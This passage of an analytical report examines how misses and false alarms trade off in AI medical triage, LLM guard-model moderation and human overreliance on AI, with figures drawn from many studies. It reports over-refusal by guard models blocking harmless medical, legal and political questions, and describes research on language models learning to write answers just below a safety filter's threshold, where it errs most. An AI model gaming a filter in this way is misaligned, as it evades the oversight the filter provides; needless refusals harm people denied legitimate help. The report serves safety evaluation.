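The 51.6% figure comes from 33 misses in 64 responses, all from four vignettes about two conditions. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In the published peer reviews of Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, a reviewer objected to this and added that 16 variants are not much of a stress test if the variations hardly change the answers. Using the variants is closer to asking about the same patient 16 times than about 16 different patients.

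During the review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 responses. Including these lowers the miss rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' institution, says the tool struggled where the danger was less obvious. That fits the data, but two such conditions are too few to estimate how often the tool struggles with less obvious emergencies.

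The miss rate also depends on which cases count as emergencies. For twelve scenarios, including appendicitis and bleeding from the upper gut, either C or D counted as correct, and ChatGPT Health gave one of the two in 99.5% of its responses. A stricter panel that required D for some of these scenarios would have counted every C response to them as a miss.

### How the answer format changes the miss rate

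Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single letter, told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and didn't let it ask questions. Pulse Today reports OpenAI's objection that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*, tested how much such choices matter. They gave the 60 vignettes, in their basic variant, to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats:

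| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, original answer form | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

For comparison, ChatGPT Health had been right on 80.0% of the same 60 basic variants and had missed one of the four emergencies.

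From the first row to the third, accuracy falls by only about three percentage points, while the miss rate triples. Of the formats in the first and last rows, the one-letter format was more accurate overall but had ten misses in 48 responses, compared with eight for the other. A difference of two responses proves nothing by itself, but someone choosing between the formats by accuracy alone would not have seen it.

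Misses in free text were often less alarming than they sound. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, then converted each answer into a letter. They were instructed to judge the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often chose C. All the emergency misses in free text were one level too low.

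A doctor who reviewed 23 of the answers considered 20 safe. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, clearly needed the emergency department. Part of the measured error is therefore disagreement among doctors about the right answer.

But asking models to choose a letter does not always improve the result. In an earlier experiment with newly written cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked five models about an asthma emergency 25 times in each format. With free answers, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, while both Claude models still recommended it every time.

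These experiments do not show that the format alone caused the missed emergencies. Each format produced new answers, so the advice itself may have differed. The six models also ran without the rest of the ChatGPT Health product. In both studies, an accuracy of around 80% is compatible with missing either a sixth or half of the emergencies. It remains unknown how many emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss among real patients.

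Ramaswamy and colleagues argued in their reply to reviewers that real performance was unlikely to be better, because the vignettes were complete and well organised. A British experiment with 1,298 adults, which Lin describes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, gives this some support. Chatbots recommended the right course of action in 56% of cases when researchers entered the full details, but in 44% when members of the public described the cases themselves. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask questions. In their free-text test, 60% of answers depended on information the patient had not yet given. They propose a test that supplies prepared answers to the chatbot's questions and measures the advice a patient receives at the end of the conversation.

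### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of emergencies. Its 112 vignettes covered 28 kinds of psychiatric problem at each of four triage levels, so a quarter were emergencies. In this study, B meant assessment within a week. The average signed error was +0.47 levels, and 763 of the 786 errors were over-triage. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) one level too low.

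The averages conceal large differences between chatbots:

| Chatbot | Accuracy | Emergencies missed | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 0 of 28 | +0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 0 of 28 | +0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 0 of 28 | +0.54 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.1% | 8 of 28 | +0.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.8% | 6 of 28 | +0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 0 of 28 | +0.44 |
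| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.5% | 2 of 28 | +0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 1 of 28 | +0.33 |
| Grok-4 | 71.8% | 1 of 26 | +0.27 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B had the same accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.2 recognised every emergency while Qwen3-235B missed more than a quarter of them. Signed error, which measures whether a system tends to over-triage or under-triage, doesn't reliably separate safe systems from unsafe ones either. Qwen3-235B tended slightly more towards over-triage than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but missed eight times as many emergencies.

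Llama 4 Maverick was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.2 but missed six more emergencies. It also made nine fewer over-triage errors, so on this test it does more harm if a missed emergency is more than 1.5 times (9 ÷ 6) as bad as an average over-triage error. If only 1% of users had an emergency and the other levels were equally common, that threshold would be about 50 times. This pair stands out among 15 chatbots, so the size of the difference may be partly due to chance.

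Successive versions of the same model give weaker evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but missed one emergency, while the older version missed none. Most people would probably still prefer the newer version because it made 29 fewer over-triage errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4, with eight more over-triage errors, but it missed no emergencies, while Sonnet 4 missed two. A difference of one or two misses in 28 could easily disappear if the test were repeated with new vignettes.

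#### Confident misses

The chatbot reported high confidence for all 23 missed emergencies and for 95.6% of all answers that included a confidence rating. A rule that referred low-confidence answers to a person would therefore have caught none of the misses.

The content of the cases better predicted which emergencies the chatbots missed. The misses came from only nine of the 28 emergency vignettes. In most of these, the person could no longer eat, stay safe or look after dependants, and the chatbot noted this but chose C because there was no suicidal intent or violence. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed the same case, a person with severe panic disorder who could not be left alone safely. Taking a majority vote among several chatbots would do little in a case like this, because they make the same mistakes.

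Doctors were often unsure about the correct level too. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and pairs of them agreed 63% of the time on average. Among the cases that at least three-quarters of the raters called emergencies, the chatbots missed 35 of 430, or 8.1%.

#### Correcting over-triage without adding misses

Weilnhammer and colleagues also found a way to make the chatbots more accurate without making them less safe. The chatbots ranked cases by urgency similarly and differed mainly in their cutoffs between levels. For each of the 13 chatbots still available, the researchers fitted a rule that translated its labels into new ones while keeping their order, then applied the rule to new messages about the same vignettes. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot recognised fewer emergencies.

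An ordered scale makes this possible because it has several thresholds. Moving the threshold between staying at home and seeing a doctor within a week can remove many errors without changing the threshold for emergency care. With only two levels, moving the threshold to remove false alarms always risks adding misses. However, the researchers did not test the rules on new cases, so each rule may partly reflect the vignettes it was fitted to.

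### When the more accurate tool also misses less

Accuracy and safety improved together in two other comparisons. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level in 77.3% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. ChatGPT under-triaged 8% of the high-risk cases, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%.

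*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two patient-facing triage tools on 10,030 emergency department records. One was GPT-5.2 with a detailed prompt. In the other, a statistical model set the urgency level and a language model wrote the text for patients. The levels came from the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

| | GPT-5.2 with a prompt | Statistical model |
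|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients under-triaged | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Level 1 patients under-triaged by two or more levels | 1.9% | 45.1% |

GPT-5.2 was more accurate, had fewer misses, and made much smaller mistakes at its worst. But it assigned two-thirds of the most urgent patients too low a triage level, which one would not expect from its accuracy or overall under-triage rate.

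The statistical model estimates an average level and rounds it, which may have made large errors more likely. If a patient is equally likely to need level 1 or level 3, the average is 2, so the model would assign level 2, which is certainly wrong and is not urgent enough half the time. A rule that minimised expected harm would assign level 1 if under-triage did enough damage. Heerschap and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model's yes-or-no questions provided too little information.

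The recorded levels came from nurses who could see the patients and measure their vital signs, which neither tool could do. Some of the misses may therefore be due to missing information rather than poor judgement. All the patients were also ill enough for the hospital to admit them, so the results provide little evidence about whether people can safely stay at home on either tool's advice.

GPT-5.2 did not do better on every test. On 12 simulated cases of stroke, heart attack or lung clot, each run 20 times, it named the right condition in 69% of runs, compared with 45% for the other tool. But its most frequent answer for each case gave too low an urgency in three of the 12 cases, compared with one for the other tool. Naming a disease and choosing the right urgency are separate tasks. Twelve cases are too few to show which tool is safer for these conditions.

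The best evidence that a more accurate classifier can make care safer comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and false alarms did not increase. AI support therefore reduces expected harm, however heavily missed cancers are weighted against false alarms.

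If 7 in every 1,000 women screened had cancer, this improvement would raise accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points. A hospital that compared the two methods on accuracy alone could easily conclude that the AI made no difference.

The trial also followed the women after screening and counted cancers that appeared before the next appointment. These were 12% less common with AI support, although the difference was not statistically significant. The advantage in detection is therefore clearer than any effect on the women's later health. But the trial measured the combined work of radiologists and software on real patients, which tests with written vignettes cannot do.

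## Moderation of language models

A company that runs a chatbot has to decide how readily its guard model should block messages. Harmful messages are usually much rarer in real traffic than in the benchmarks developers use to compare guard models. A guard model with excellent benchmark scores can therefore block more harmless messages than harmful ones. Setting it to block less readily reduces these errors but lets more harmful messages through.

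### Prompts, answers and what follows a flag

A guard model can check the user's prompt, the language model's answer, or both. A check on the prompt stops a harmful request before the language model writes anything, but the guard model has to classify the request without access to the answer. A check on the answer examines the text that could cause harm.

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that checks both prompts and answers in financial, medical and legal text. They label a harmful request followed by a refusal as a harmful prompt with a safe answer. A missed harmful prompt therefore leads to harm only if the language model complies and the guard also misses the harmful answer.

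Checking both the prompt and the answer adds false alarms. On its own test set, ExpGuard flags 2.4% of harmless prompts and 6.8% of harmless answers. At those rates, a system that blocks whenever either check flags something would block between 6.8% and 9.2% of harmless exchanges. It would miss only the harmful exchanges that get past both checks, and their number depends on how often both checks miss the same exchange.

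After the classifier flags a message, the system may replace the answer with a refusal, block the prompt or show a warning. Some developers let the operator choose how strict to be. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. In *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), counting controversial messages as unsafe tripled Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate. NVIDIA's Aegis Guard has a defensive version, which treats borderline messages as unsafe, and a permissive one, which treats them as safe. Customers of Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails can't choose an exact threshold because, according to *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), these services do not return a probability of harm.

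### One harmful prompt in a thousand

In Choi and colleagues' results, ExpGuard catches 86.2% of harmful prompts when false alarms are limited to 1%, and 91.3% when the limit is 5%, averaged over the three fields. On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, 98.9% of its flags would be correct at the 1% setting. The table shows what the same rates would mean for 100,000 prompts if one in a thousand were harmful.

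| | No filter | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses (of 100) | 100 | 14 | 9 |
| False alarms (of 99,900) | 0 | 999 | 4,995 |
| Precision | – | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.0% |

At the 1% setting, the filter flags about twelve harmless prompts for every harmful one. A filter that never flagged anything would have the highest accuracy, just as always predicting "no tornado" would have been more accurate than Finley's tornado forecasts.

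A threshold can be the right choice even when its precision is low. The 1% setting does less harm than no filter if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The 5% setting catches about five more harmful prompts than the 1% setting but blocks 3,996 more harmless ones, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 780 times as bad. Between those two ratios, the 1% setting is the best of the three options, even though more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

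Developers still have reasons to want fewer flags. A user whose question is blocked may complain at once, while a miss often goes unnoticed. Chu and colleagues, who work at a telecommunications company, say that in their experience false alarms can substantially degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs. But to keep its recall of 86.2% and have half its flags be correct, ExpGuard would need to lower its false-alarm rate below 0.09%. A team that can't improve the model that much can raise precision only by raising the threshold, which adds misses.

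The rate of one harmful prompt in a thousand is an assumption, and real traffic varies. Chu and colleagues used logs from an experimental Taiwanese chatbot. Automatic tools selected 930 of 21,012 distinct prompts for people to check, and the checkers judged 48 harmful, or about one in 440 of all the prompts. The true share could be higher, because nobody read the other 20,082. In ToxicChat, a benchmark built from prompts to another chatbot, about 7% of the prompts are harmful.

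ExpGuard's recall of 86.2% is probably too optimistic for general use, because Choi and colleagues built the test set with much the same method as the training data. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate averaged 58.1% on five public benchmarks and was 54.4% on ToxicChat. Some users adapt to filters, so recall on their requests may be even lower.

A second check can make a low threshold practical. In Constitutional Classifiers++, a system Ball and Haupt mention, a second classifier examines only the conversations that the first could not classify confidently. If a second check cleared 95% of ExpGuard's false alarms at the 1% setting and confirmed 95% of its correct flags, about 50 false alarms and 82 correct flags would remain. Precision would rise from 8% to 62%, but there would be about four more misses.

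The second check can be slow because it runs on few messages. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes Arbiter, a guard model that writes a case for "safe" and a case for "unsafe" before deciding. Arbiter takes 0.66 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.07 for a model that doesn't reason. If it checked only the 1.1% of prompts that a faster model had flagged, it would add less than a hundredth of a second per prompt on average.

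### The same guard model on three test sets

Islam and colleagues trained one version of Arbiter on the WildGuardMix dataset and tested it on three benchmarks. The share of harmful prompts in the table follows from the other figures.

| Test set | Harmful prompts | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 54% | 92.2% | 38.5% | 73.7% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 86.3% | 6.2% | 91.6% |
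| ToxicChat | 7% | 87.9% | 5.2% | 56.5% |

Precision is lowest on ToxicChat, even though the false-alarm rate is also lowest there, because few ToxicChat prompts are harmful. On AEGIS2.0, the model flags more than a third of harmless prompts and still has a precision of 73.7%. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful and the error rates were the same as on ToxicChat, only one flag in 60 would be correct.

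The error rates also change between test sets, perhaps partly because the datasets draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. A version of Arbiter trained on AEGIS2.0 had a false-alarm rate of only 13.5% on that benchmark, but it missed 14.0% of harmful prompts instead of 7.8%. An operator therefore can't rely on either error rate from a benchmark without checking that the benchmark's definition of harm matches the service's own rules.

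### What F1 leaves out

Most comparisons of guard models rank them by F1. On a test set with 100 harmful prompts, a filter that misses 18 of them and raises no false alarms has the same F1, 0.90, as a filter that misses none and raises 22 false alarms.

In Choi and colleagues' tests on AEGIS2.0 prompts, the two versions of Aegis Guard had almost the same F1 score (81.2 out of 100 for the defensive version and 81.1 for the permissive one) but made different errors. The defensive version missed 12.9% of harmful prompts and flagged 35.0% of harmless ones, while the permissive version missed 23.5% and flagged 17.0%.

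The guard model with the higher F1 can also be the one that misses more. The table shows three pairs, the first two from Choi and colleagues and the third from Islam and colleagues:

| Test set | Guard model | F1 | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | WildGuard | 94.5 | 9.0% | 1.2% |
| XSTest | ExpGuard | 92.9 | 1.5% | 10.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | 79.1 | 21.1% | 9.3% |
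| OpenAI Moderation | WildGuard | 72.0 | 4.2% | 30.6% |
| AEGIS2.0 | Arbiter, trained on AEGIS2.0 | 87.1 | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| AEGIS2.0 | Arbiter, trained on WildGuardMix | 81.9 | 7.8% | 38.5% |

XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which contain alarming words. WildGuard misses 18 of the harmful prompts and ExpGuard misses 3, but WildGuard raises 24 fewer false alarms. WildGuard is more accurate on this test, but it does more harm than ExpGuard if a miss is more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. This threshold is about 2.8 for the OpenAI pair and 3.5 for the two versions of Arbiter.

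These ratios apply only to the test sets. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, they rise to about 1,280, 1,260 and 4,060. The guard model with the higher F1 would then be the better choice unless misses were extremely harmful. Failing to catch instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people may be that harmful, but failing to catch an insult probably isn't. A single threshold for every kind of harm will therefore be too lenient for some and too strict for others.

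Kang and colleagues compared 19 guard models on text about eight fields, with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. On human-resources text for one group of companies, the 5-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian had a higher F1 than the 3-billion-parameter version (84.6 against 80.1) but caught fewer of the unsafe examples (80.4% against 89.1%).

On social-media text, the 19 models averaged 70.1% precision and 47.9% recall. A filter's precision is higher than its recall exactly when it has more misses than false alarms. Kang and colleagues call this pattern "conservative bias", but it is the opposite of what this report calls conservatism.

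#### A training choice that favoured fewer flags

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 for Taiwanese users with three different mixes of training data. Two mixes included extra harmful prompts, which a language model had generated from safe ones. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and cover a test set of 133 harmful and 532 harmless prompts.

| Training data | F1 | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms |
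|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmful, nothing generated | 0.956 | 98.2% | 3 | 9 |
| Half harmful, some generated | 0.962 | 98.5% | 5 | 5 |
| 7% harmful, some generated | 0.965 | 98.6% | 8 | 1 |

F1, accuracy and the number of missed harmful prompts all rise from row to row. Chu and colleagues chose the last version as their final model, TWGuard. All three versions are much better than the original Llama Guard 3, which missed 58 harmful prompts and raised 14 false alarms.

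TWGuard does more harm than the first version on this test if a miss is more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a miss would have to be about 400 times as bad for TWGuard to do more harm. Choosing TWGuard may well have been right for a general chatbot, but F1 can't show whether it was, and the three versions differ by only a few prompts.

A lower threshold might catch the extra missed prompts, because a model trained on data with few harmful examples gives lower scores. TWGuard also ranks prompts slightly better than the other two versions, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

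TWGuard raised one false alarm on 532 harmless prompts, but this sample is also too small to estimate its precision in use. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, about a third of its flags would be correct at the measured false-alarm rate of 0.2%. However, the result is compatible with a true rate of 0.9%, at which fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

#### Weighted F1

Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless messages, weighted by how common each type is. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the main measure, partly because harmless queries are more common in real use and blocking them makes a system less usable.

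When most traffic is harmless, weighted F1 gives almost no weight to missed harmful prompts. With one harmful prompt in a thousand, a filter that never flags anything has a weighted F1 of 0.9985, and ExpGuard at its 1% setting has 0.9941. In Kuamr and colleagues' results, Azure Content Safety scored a perfect 1.000 on three sets of harmless prompts and 0.010 on SAGE, a set of harmful ones. If every SAGE prompt was harmful, Azure caught about one in 200. Kuamr and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, so their ranking of products needs independent confirmation.

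### Over-refusal

Blocking harmless messages can cause harm. Someone who asks about the highest safe dose of a painkiller may take too much if the chatbot refuses to answer. A security engineer often has to understand an attack to stop it, so a refusal can leave a system exposed. The harm from a false alarm includes these outcomes, which lower the cost ratio r.

In Choi and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 2 flagged 36.0% of harmless medical prompts and 24.5% of harmless legal ones. It also missed 23.7% of harmful medical prompts. If one medical prompt in a thousand were harmful, this filter would be better than no filter only if a miss were more than about 470 times as bad as a false alarm. For ExpGuard, which flags 2.1% of harmless medical prompts and misses 14.2% of harmful ones, a miss would have to be only about 24 times as bad. The harmless prompts in this test are about sensitive terms,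 though, so both models would probably flag fewer everyday medical questions.

Across the three fields, Llama Guard 3 flagged 9.3% of harmless prompts, down from 25.2% for the previous version, but its miss rate rose from 26.9% to 41.8%. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, Llama Guard 3 would classify about 91% of prompts correctly, compared with about 75% for the older version. At that rate, it would still do more harm than the older version if a miss were more than about 1,070 times as bad as a false alarm. On public benchmarks of general prompts, Llama Guard 3 had slightly fewer false alarms and also fewer misses on average, so a team that checked only those benchmarks would not have seen the higher miss rate in the three fields.

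Test labels can also hide over-refusal. Choi and colleagues had three language models label each prompt and required two of them to agree. One prompt asked how to perform Durkan's test, in which the examiner presses on the wrist to check for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two of the three models classed it as a request for unqualified professional advice, which counts as harmful. A filter that blocked the question would therefore be scored as correct. Banking professionals on the research team checked the labels for the financial prompts, but no specialists checked the medical or legal ones.

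What counts as a false alarm also depends on where people live. In the Taiwanese test, Qwen3Guard in strict mode raised 21 false alarms, 18 of them about politics. One flagged prompt was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine from the point of view of Taiwan's president. This may be sensitive in some Mandarin-speaking regions, but the annotators considered it ordinary civic discussion in Taiwan.

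A blocked user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, whereas the victim of a missed danger may never have used the chatbot. This is a good reason to set r well above 1, but false alarms still matter. People with urgent questions may not have time to try again, and the filter will repeatedly block people such as nurses and security staff because of the subjects they work on.

A false alarm would do less harm if a flag led to a more careful answer instead of a refusal, and the operator could then set a lower threshold. Chu and colleagues told annotators to mark a prompt as unsafe only if a filter should block it outright. They left sensitive or controversial prompts to the language model, which can give a balanced answer or explain a risk, while a filter can usually only pass or block a prompt.

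### Training the language model to suit its filter

So far only the filter has changed, but developers also train language models to produce fewer answers that the filter would block. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this training can make the system less safe, because the model may learn to write answers that score just below the threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes.

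Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards answers that score far from the threshold on either side. If t is the filter's estimate of the probability that an answer is harmful, and u is a separate score for helpfulness, the reward is

u + |t − 0.5|.

The system shows clearly safe answers and easily blocks clearly harmful ones. Ball and Haupt prove that scores at the threshold are the worst for the whole system if the value of showing an answer never rises as t rises, the value of refusing it never falls, and the threshold is already the best one.

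Four models were trained with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated what would reach the user. A blocked answer automatically got the best harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score, 1 on a scale of 1 to 4.

| Language model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
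| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, and the only drop in helpfulness was not statistically significant, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing everything. But each result comes from a single training run, and Ball and Haupt do not report the filter's misses and false alarms separately. They also compare each model with its untrained original rather than with a model trained in the usual way to avoid the filter, so the results show that the training helped but not that it works better than the standard method.

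When the reward left out the helpfulness score, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. Its harmfulness fell to 0.01, but its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. The three larger models did well without it, becoming slightly more helpful on harmless prompts and less helpful on openly harmful ones.

Another version rewarded the models for making their answers to harmful prompts more obviously harmful, so that the filter could catch them more easily. The models refused less often and wrote more explicit material, some of which the filter missed. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models, nearly doubling for the largest, from 0.14 to 0.27. Helpfulness fell for all four.

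The fixed threshold is a problem if misses are worse than false alarms. If a miss is nine times as bad (r = 9), the right threshold is 10%, so the method should discourage answers that score 10%. The formula instead gives such an answer 0.4 out of a possible 0.5 for distance from the threshold, because it measures that distance from 50%. A developer would need to change both the filter's threshold and the 0.5 in the reward.

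Ball and Haupt also acknowledge the risk that the filter is confident but wrong. A harmful answer that the filter scores at 0% earns the full reward for distance from the threshold, so training could make such answers more common. The filter would then have fewer uncertain cases but miss more harmful answers. They leave open what happens if the operator later replaces the filter, since answers far from the old filter's threshold may be close to the new one's.

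## How people and other safeguards respond

A shielded agent tends to find the actions whose risk its critic underestimates, and people also adapt to a classifier. A new classifier can therefore make a system less safe even if it has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the old one. This is consistent with the earlier result about dominating ROC curves, which counts only the classifier's own errors. In many systems, a nurse, a code reviewer or a second filter catches some of the dangers that the classifier misses.

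If the classifier has a miss rate of m, and later checks catch a share v of its misses, the miss rate of the whole system is

m(1 − v).

Suppose the old classifier misses 10% of dangerous cases and later checks catch 80% of those, so 2% get through. If a new classifier misses only 5%, more dangerous cases will get through than before unless the later checks catch at least 60% of its misses.

### Overreliance

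Overreliance means trusting a tool more than its reliability warrants. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not flag. Errors of omission are the main worry when a classifier passes a dangerous case.

Checking less can be reasonable for a reviewer, who saves effort while others suffer most of the harm. Suppose one case in 100 is dangerous. If the old classifier misses 10% of dangerous cases, about one in 1,000 of the cases it passes is dangerous. If the new one misses 5%, the figure is about one in 2,000. A reviewer who thinks careful checking is worthwhile only when at least one case in 1,500 is dangerous will check everything the old classifier passes and nothing the new one passes. If careful checking catches 80% of the classifier's misses, switching to the new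 classifier raises the system's miss rate from 2% to 5%.

#### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a person who can find the right answer with a fixed amount of effort, and who makes that effort only if the AI's signal leaves enough doubt. Decisions are perfect when the AI is useless, because the person always checks, and when the AI is perfect, because no check is needed. In between, the person sometimes trusts a wrong signal, so the person's accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

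To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that included a maths test, so every decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice.

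| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. Their decisions were one percentage point more accurate, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also took their confidence into account, their advantage was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The experiment is good evidence that people check less when the AI is better, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions as a result.

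Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, so the recruiters' involvement reduced accuracy. He also notes that the instructions said the better AI performed "very well" and the other AI performed "well". The wording may have affected the recruiters more than the stated accuracy did.

#### Doctors and language models

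*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of cases, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. Their final answer was right in only 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong.

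The physician's first answer was right in 48 of those 92 cases. Physicians kept that answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap. Physicians had some reason to trust the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions with a supporting citation and 65.8% of the others.

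Randomised trials described in *AI Consilium* (2026) also found that doctors working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone. In another experiment described there, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Asking people to decide before they see the advice can reduce overreliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Chanda and colleagues' physicians decided before seeing the AI's advice, so doctors who see it first might catch even fewer of its errors.

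However, less checking does not always mean less safety. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said they checked more when the stakes were high and accepted low-stakes results more readily, although some had also stopped checking without noticing at the time. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers without raising more false alarms. To show that overreliance cancels out a more accurate tool's benefit, a study has to vary the tool's accuracy and count the dangers that both the tool and the person miss. The recruiter experiment varied accuracy but counted all errors equally.

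#### When the most accurate model is not the best partner

A more accurate model can be a worse partner even for someone who relies on it sensibly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model a person who sees a recommendation with a confidence level, then either accepts it or solves the task alone. A right decision earns 1 unit, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task costs λ in time and effort. If the person working alone is right with probability a, and the AI's stated confidence p is accurate, the expected payoffs are:

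- accept: p − (1 − p)β
- solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ

Accepting a recommendation is at least as good as solving the task oneself when p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β), where p is the confidence in the recommendation, a is the person's accuracy, λ is the penalty for solving the task and β is the penalty for a mistake. If the person is always right, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, the person should accept any recommendation with a confidence of at least 75%. If β is 99, the threshold rises to 99.5%.

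Below the threshold, the model's accuracy makes no difference because the person ignores its advice. Here are two calibrated models, each used on 100 cases with a threshold of 75%:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with 95% confidence | 50 | 70 |
| Other cases | 50 with 70% confidence | 30 with 50% confidence |
| Model's accuracy | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Team's expected payoff per case | 0.70 | 0.78 |

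Model X is more accurate, but Model Y saves the person from solving 20 more cases.

Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected payoff and compared them with models trained on cross-entropy. For a simple model that predicted which hospital patients would die, training for team payoff lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 87.7% and raised the expected payoff from 0.694 to 0.760. But the expected payoff can rise when a model becomes more confident in right answers, even if the person's decisions stay the same. The payoff from the actual decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and it fell in all eight comparisons on real data. The experiments also simulated the person and treated misses and false alarms as equally bad. The results support the principle that accuracy alone is the wrong target, but they don't support training a safety classifier this way.

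### Alarm fatigue

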